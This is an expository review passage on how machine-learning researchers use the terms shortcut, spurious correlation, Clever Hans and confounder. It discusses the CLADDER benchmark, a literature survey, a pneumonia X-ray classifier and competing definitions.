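Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, apply this distinction to CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They generated 9,866 new questions, so a model was unlikely to have memorised them. Recent models still scored above 90%, but patterns in the questions make them easier than they look. Many questions state how likely an outcome is with and without some action, and ask whether the action makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, although a proper analysis must also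 consider the other causes the question describes.

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a fairly simple classifier, on surface features of the questions, and it was right 87% of the time. When they removed the background and the description of the causes from the questions, the accuracy of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even after they removed numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

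The deletions show that the models can answer many of the questions without the information that a causal analysis needs. Clarke and colleagues also conclude that the models probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data, but accept that nobody can verify this without the data. To show that models can learn the patterns from such questions, they fine-tuned four models that had probably had little or no exposure to CLADDER. Their scores rose from between 52% and 64% to above 80% after 2,000 examples. But a model might also compare the two numbers without having seen CLADDER, because that is an obvious approach.

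Results on CounterBench, a benchmark with similar questions, give mixed evidence. The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance, which fits the second row of the table. However, the random forest scored 79.1%, so some of the surface patterns in CLADDER also work on CounterBench. If the language models had learned those patterns, they should have beaten chance too. Clarke and colleagues infer that the language models rely on a different combination of features, but this leaves open what that combination is and whether it came from CLADDER.

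## Surveys of usage and proposals for a common vocabulary

Researchers who test language models use "shortcut" for at least four different faults. Bell and Wang looked for similar variety across machine learning by studying the reasons researchers give for calling a correlation spurious. They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had at least one citation and were free to read in full. They then did their analysis in two rounds.

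1. They picked 200 of the papers at random and discarded low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those about "shortcut connections", a design element of some networks. To the 49 that remained they added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Each of them coded the 65 papers separately, and they then compared their readings and agreed on a list of reasons.
2. With a research assistant, they screened the other 513 papers, kept 222 and sorted them using the same list.

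This gave them 287 papers. A paper could count towards several reasons, or towards none if it didn't explain what it meant.

| Why the correlation is a problem | Papers | Share | What a researcher still has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability: it won't hold in new data | 126 | 44% | Which new data matter |
| Relevance: the cue has nothing to do with the task | 104 | 36% | What exactly the task is |
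| Harmfulness: using it hurts people | 80 | 28% | Which harms to avoid |
| Human-likeness: a person wouldn't use the cue | 53 | 18% | How people do the task |
| Causality: the correlation isn't causal | 12 | 4% | What causes what |

The last row is the meaning in statistics textbooks, and only one paper in 24 uses it.

Bell and Wang argue that researchers rarely fill in the right-hand column. Their example for relevance is an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a freshwater fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet's list of labels includes "tench" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person".

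Generalizability is also underspecified unless researchers say which distributions a correlation should generalize to. Every correlation fails in some distribution, so no decision rule works on all of them, and an unqualified requirement to generalize rules out every correlation. Human-likeness assumes a settled account of how people see, but most psychological research has studied people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about vision differ substantially elsewhere. Developers also often want a system to do better than people, which may require using cues that people don't.

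The reasons can also conflict. Online abuse targets some minority groups so often that mentions of them correlate with toxic comments. That correlation is stable, so it passes the test of generalizability, but it fails the test of harmfulness because a filter that uses it will penalize harmless comments in which people mention their own identity. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Researchers call the link between gender and hair colour spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that a hair-colour classifier that used it would cause much harm through demeaning portrayals.

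### Four complaints about one pneumonia classifier

Bell and Wang illustrate the reasons with a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues tested networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps showed that a network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. The token's position varies slightly between hospitals, so it indicates where the image was taken, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others.

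A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose hospitals A and B each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 30% of those at A and 5% of those at B have pneumonia. A network that looks only at the token gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low score. Its AUC across both hospitals is 0.72, well above the 0.5 of random guessing. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, because it can't tell one patient from another.

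A critic could make four complaints about such a network.

- The token is not a sign of disease in the lungs, so it is irrelevant to the task.
- The network will fail at a hospital with different habits or a different rate of pneumonia.
- A doctor would not diagnose pneumonia from a token.
- Patients may come to harm, for example if those with pneumonia at hospital B go untreated because of their low scores.

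Each complaint needs different evidence. Testing a model at a new hospital provides evidence about the generalizability complaint, but the result can depend on how the tester averages the scores. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT EECS, describes models that were among the best at one hospital but the worst for up to 75% of the patients at another, where a high average hid the failure.

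One of these complaints can also hold when another doesn't. If only hospitals A and B ever use the network, and nothing there changes, the complaint about generalizability no longer applies. The complaint about harm still does, because the network can't pick out the sick patients at B. The complaint about human-likeness is weaker than it looks, because a good doctor also considers how common a disease is among the patients at hand, though a good doctor wouldn't stop there. Even relevance depends on the task. The hospital is useful information for ranking all 2,000 patients by risk, but a distraction for someone who wants a second opinion on what the lungs look like.

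### What the counts leave out

The search covered three terms and would have missed papers that use only "annotation artifacts", "dataset bias" or "Clever Hans", so the percentages describe the literature on spurious correlations and shortcuts, not research on all five words. Bell and Wang also don't break the counts down by search term, so they can't show whether researchers who write "shortcut" describe different problems from those who write "spurious correlation". That would be the most useful thing to know before merging the two terms.

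Another problem is that Bell and Wang kept 49 of the 200 papers in their first round of screening, or about 25%, but 222 of the 513 in their second, or 43%. If the first 200 were a random draw and the standard stayed the same, they should have kept about 76. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so they probably screened more strictly at first. This could shift the percentages by some points, but hardly enough to make causality a common reason.

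The coding also rests on judgement, and the article doesn't report how often the coders agreed before discussing their codings. Relying on a short quotation can misclassify a paper. Under "relevance", Bell and Wang quote Joshi and colleagues on features that are irrelevant to the label and neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting it. That describes the name "Spielberg" in a film review, but the paper's main point was that other features, such as the word "not", are necessary and still cause problems.

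### Relevant features and the models that use them

Bell and Wang describe how researchers use the words, whereas *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* proposes how they should. Geirhos and colleagues had made an earlier attempt in 2020 to bring such failures together under the name "shortcut learning". Steinmann and colleagues build on it, but they begin with the data. For a given task, some of the input features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Then

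- a correlation between the target and a feature outside this relevant set is spurious, and
- a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

Their example is classifying birds as landbirds or waterbirds by the birds' own characteristics. The relevant set includes features such as beak and foot shape but not the background, so the correlation between water and waterbirds is spurious. The term "shortcut" applies only once a model relies on the water.

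This definition changes what "shortcut" refers to. Geirhos and colleagues used the word for a whole decision rule that passes an i.i.d. test and fails an o.o.d. test, while Steinmann and colleagues use it for a model's reliance on a particular kind of cue, whether or not the model fails a test. A rule that tells cows from camels by the background only when the animal's shape is unclear was a borderline case under the 2020 definition. It clearly involves a shortcut under the new one, because it uses the grass as a cue. The new definition is easier to apply to a single cue, but it doesn't measure how much harm the cue does.

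Steinmann and colleagues also separate spurious correlations by origin. A world-induced correlation exists outside the dataset. For example, waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how someone collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on all the pictures of waterbirds and none of the landbirds. A larger and more careful collection would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

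A correlation can both occur naturally and be induced on purpose, as in the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues built to test whether models rely on backgrounds. Steinmann and colleagues count correlations in research datasets of this kind as induced on purpose, yet they also use waterbirds to illustrate a naturally occurring correlation. Both descriptions are right, because waterbirds tend to appear near water and Sagawa and colleagues chose how strong to make that correlation in the dataset.

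The new definitions are hard to stick to, even for the people who wrote them. A few pages after defining shortcuts in terms of models, Steinmann and colleagues write that "shortcuts exist in many, if not most, datasets". By their own definitions, the datasets contain spurious correlations rather than shortcuts.

### Clever Hans and confounders

Steinmann and colleagues say that Clever Hans behaviour corresponds to their definition of a shortcut. The definition fits the source tag on the horse pictures, which was outside the relevant set, correlated with the label and influenced a trained model. It fits less well in anomaly detection, where they say Clever Hans behaviour also occurs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* attributes the effect there less to the data than to the models, whose structure keeps them from detecting the relevant features however much data they get. If the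 training set contains only normal examples, it can't contain a spurious correlation between a cue and the label "anomalous" for the model to learn.

It seems better to treat learned shortcuts as one cause of Clever Hans behaviour among several. Someone could still defend the equation by pointing to the test data. If a model flags scratched objects because of the scratch's shadow, then shadows must go with scratches in the pictures it gets right, and that correlation would be spurious by the definition. But the definition would then no longer explain where the behaviour came from, and Steinmann and colleagues describe Clever Hans behaviour as something models pick up from their training data.

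Steinmann and colleagues give more persuasive advice on "confounder". They assume that a bird's characteristics (its appearance and abilities) determine both where it lives and whether people call it a waterbird. The characteristics are therefore the confounder, the common cause that produces the correlation between background and label. In much of machine learning, "confounder" instead means the unwanted cue, which here is the background. An engineer told to stop a model from using the confounder would, if they took the word in its causal sense, train the model to ignore the bird's characteristics.

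Not every misleading cue involves a common cause either. Suppose a disease leads doctors to prescribe a drug, and a model detects the disease from the prescription. There is one chain of causes and no confounder, but the model will fail if doctors start giving the drug for other reasons. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with a chain of three variables, A → B → C, in which a model predicts B from C. They write that the prediction becomes unreliable when someone intervenes on B. That seems to be a slip, because C would still follow B, whereas intervening on C breaks the link.

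One survey recommends keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning and using "shortcut" otherwise. Delzer and Bender cite the survey but still call the cue a confounder.

### Attributes and groups

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define spurious correlation differently. Each training example has a label *y* and a "spurious attribute" *a*, such as a background, which is "non-predictive" of the label. A spurious correlation is an association ⟨*y*, *a*⟩ between the two, where the same attribute occurs with more than one label in the training data. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group.

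The cows and camels example has four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The definition suits methods such as Group DRO, which focus on the group on which a model performs worst, because it specifies the groups they need.

As a definition of "spurious correlation", it is partly circular because it starts from a "spurious attribute". The only other guidance is the word "non-predictive", but grass is predictive in the collection where 90% of the animals on it are cows. Steinmann and colleagues object that even a correlation of 1, the strongest possible, can be spurious, and that strength should not be the criterion.

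By "non-predictive", Ye and colleagues may mean "not predictive in new data", since elsewhere in the survey they describe features that predict the label in training and stop doing so in the test data. That reading would answer the objection about strength. But their definition also requires the attribute to occur with more than one label in the training data, which excludes perfect correlations. If every cow in a collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, each background would occur with only one label, and the definition would find no spurious correlation. Yet this is the case in which a model is most likely to go wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues' bird networks did worst when every training background matched the bird.

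The definition also fails at the other extreme, when the data are balanced. If each of the four groups has 250 pictures, grass occurs with two labels and really is non-predictive. Under a literal reading of the definition, grass is then spuriously correlated with the label, even though background and animal are unrelated.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the survey under a new title, *The Clever Hans Mirage*. It opens with the horse and says that modern models are "no different". Both versions also explain informally that features and correlations are "spurious" because they tend to change when real-world data shift. This explanation matches Bell and Wang's generalizability. It works better than the formal definition because it includes the perfect correlation, as long as that correlation is likely to break elsewhere, and excludes the balanced collection.

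### Blue borders and the word "not"

Two cases from earlier research show what the proposals can handle. In one, a network used the blue borders added to Lapuschkin and colleagues' photographs as evidence of an aeroplane.

Under Steinmann and colleagues' definition, the correlation is spurious because a border added by software is not relevant to whether a photograph shows an aeroplane, and the network's use of the border is a shortcut. The correlation's origin is harder to classify. Aeroplanes do appear against the sky, which is world-induced, but the border came from preparing the pictures after they were collected. Steinmann and colleagues trace sampling-induced correlations to selection bias, but nobody selected anything here. They also mention measurement errors, which are closer. It is also unclear whether the network "based" its decisions on the border, because it recognised the aeroplanes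 as well and the border only added to the score.

Under Ye and colleagues' definition, the borders could count as a spurious attribute if they also occurred in other classes, as they presumably did in photographs of birds in flight. But to form groups, someone would first have to sort the pictures by whether they had a blue border. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the borders when they first looked through the heatmaps, so they could have formed the groups only after the difficult step of noticing the borders.

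The other case is the word "not" in natural language inference, where it often appears in examples labeled "contradiction". Steinmann and colleagues' definition requires deciding whether "not" belongs to the relevant set. It must, because the right label often depends on it. Under this definition, the correlation between "not" and contradiction is therefore not spurious, so a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees the word is not taking a shortcut, however often it is wrong.

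The definition fails here because it divides cues into those a model should use and those it should ignore, but the model needs this cue and uses it wrongly. The same problem arises with texture in photographs and distance in the car wash question. One could repair the definition by treating "the word 'not' alone" and "the word together with its premise" as separate features and calling only the second relevant. But that amounts to describing the intended rule, which researchers can seldom do in full. The 2020 definition has less trouble with this case because "Answer 'contradiction' if there is a 'not'" is a rule that fails once testers change the premises.

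Ye and colleagues' approach makes the opposite mistake. It would count "not" as a spurious attribute, because the word occurs with all three labels and how often it goes with contradiction depends on who wrote the sentences. It would then treat "not" like "Spielberg", by balancing the groups until the word makes no difference to accuracy. Joshi and colleagues found that this doesn't work for words that a model needs.

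*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder et al., 2025) offers a more flexible measure that may help. It splits what two features reveal about a label into unique information, which comes from only one feature, redundant information, which is available from either, and synergistic information, which appears only when both are known. A simple correlation between "not" and the label misses the synergistic information that "not" and its premise provide together. The paper combines these quantities into a score for a dataset's spuriousness before any model is trained. On six benchmark datasets, the score agreed with results from trained models, such as worst-group accuracy. This agreement is encouraging, but the score is still only a prediction about models, and models have not always relied on strong associations in their training data.

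### One vocabulary or several

The main argument for a common vocabulary is that researchers miss each other's work. Steinmann and colleagues list seven earlier surveys that each cover a single term, five of them "shortcut", one "spurious correlation" and one "confounder". The same finding can also appear under different terms. The pneumonia networks are listed as shortcuts in Steinmann and colleagues' survey, as spurious correlations in Ye and colleagues' and as Clever Hans predictors in Delzer and Bender's study. Someone who searched for only one of these terms could easily assume that one finding is all there is, or mistake three accounts of the same finding for separate findings.

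Researchers overlook methods in the same way. Delzer and Bender point out that standard comparisons of correction methods had left out two from research on explanations, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation. They included both in their own comparison and found counterfactual knowledge distillation to be the most consistent method.

They also combined tools from two communities, which required knowing both literatures. They ran every correction method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, the program for sorting heatmaps. The combination worked only partly because of SpRAy's limits.

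Steinmann and colleagues see a similar opportunity in computer security. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small coloured patch to a few training pictures and gives them all the same label, such as "horse". The trained model behaves normally on pictures without the patch but labels any picture with the patch "horse". The patch is outside the relevant set and correlates with the label, so it fits their definition of a spurious correlation. They suggest that methods for finding backdoors might also find accidental shortcuts. This is plausible, but a backdoor patch is rare and designed to determine the label by itself, while grass is common and only one cue among many, so a method that finds one could well miss the other.

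One argument against merging the words is that they indicate different kinds of evidence. "Annotation artifact" usually means that someone examined a dataset, and "Clever Hans" that someone looked inside a trained model. If both become "shortcut", a good score from a hypothesis-only classifier will sound like a finding about models that read both sentences. Merging the words would also make the different complaints harder to tell apart. An engineer might answer the complaint about relevance by cropping the metal token out of the X-rays, and the one about generalizability by adding pictures from more hospitals, but neither step shows that patients are safe.

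A common name could also mislead, because the failures it covers may not be a single problem. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found that the best method on one benchmark could be among the worst on another. Ye and colleagues themselves list it as an open question whether different correction methods "address the same or distinct failure modes". If the failures are distinct, researchers who treat the words as synonyms will expect a method to work on problems it does not suit.

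Established usage also makes a common vocabulary harder to adopt. Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature spurious only once a classifier has picked it up, while Steinmann and colleagues call such a feature a shortcut. Readers who adopted the newer terms would have to translate the older paper each time they used it, and some new papers will keep using the old senses.

Supporters of a common vocabulary mostly want papers to be easier to find, while most objections concern how results are stated. Researchers can meet much of both demands. Those who study annotation artifacts can list "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" as keywords, so that other communities find their paper, and still state in the text that they examined a dataset and tested no model. Steinmann and colleagues' distinction between a correlation and its use would help them word this, and it doesn't require anyone to accept that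 Clever Hans behaviour and shortcuts are the same thing.
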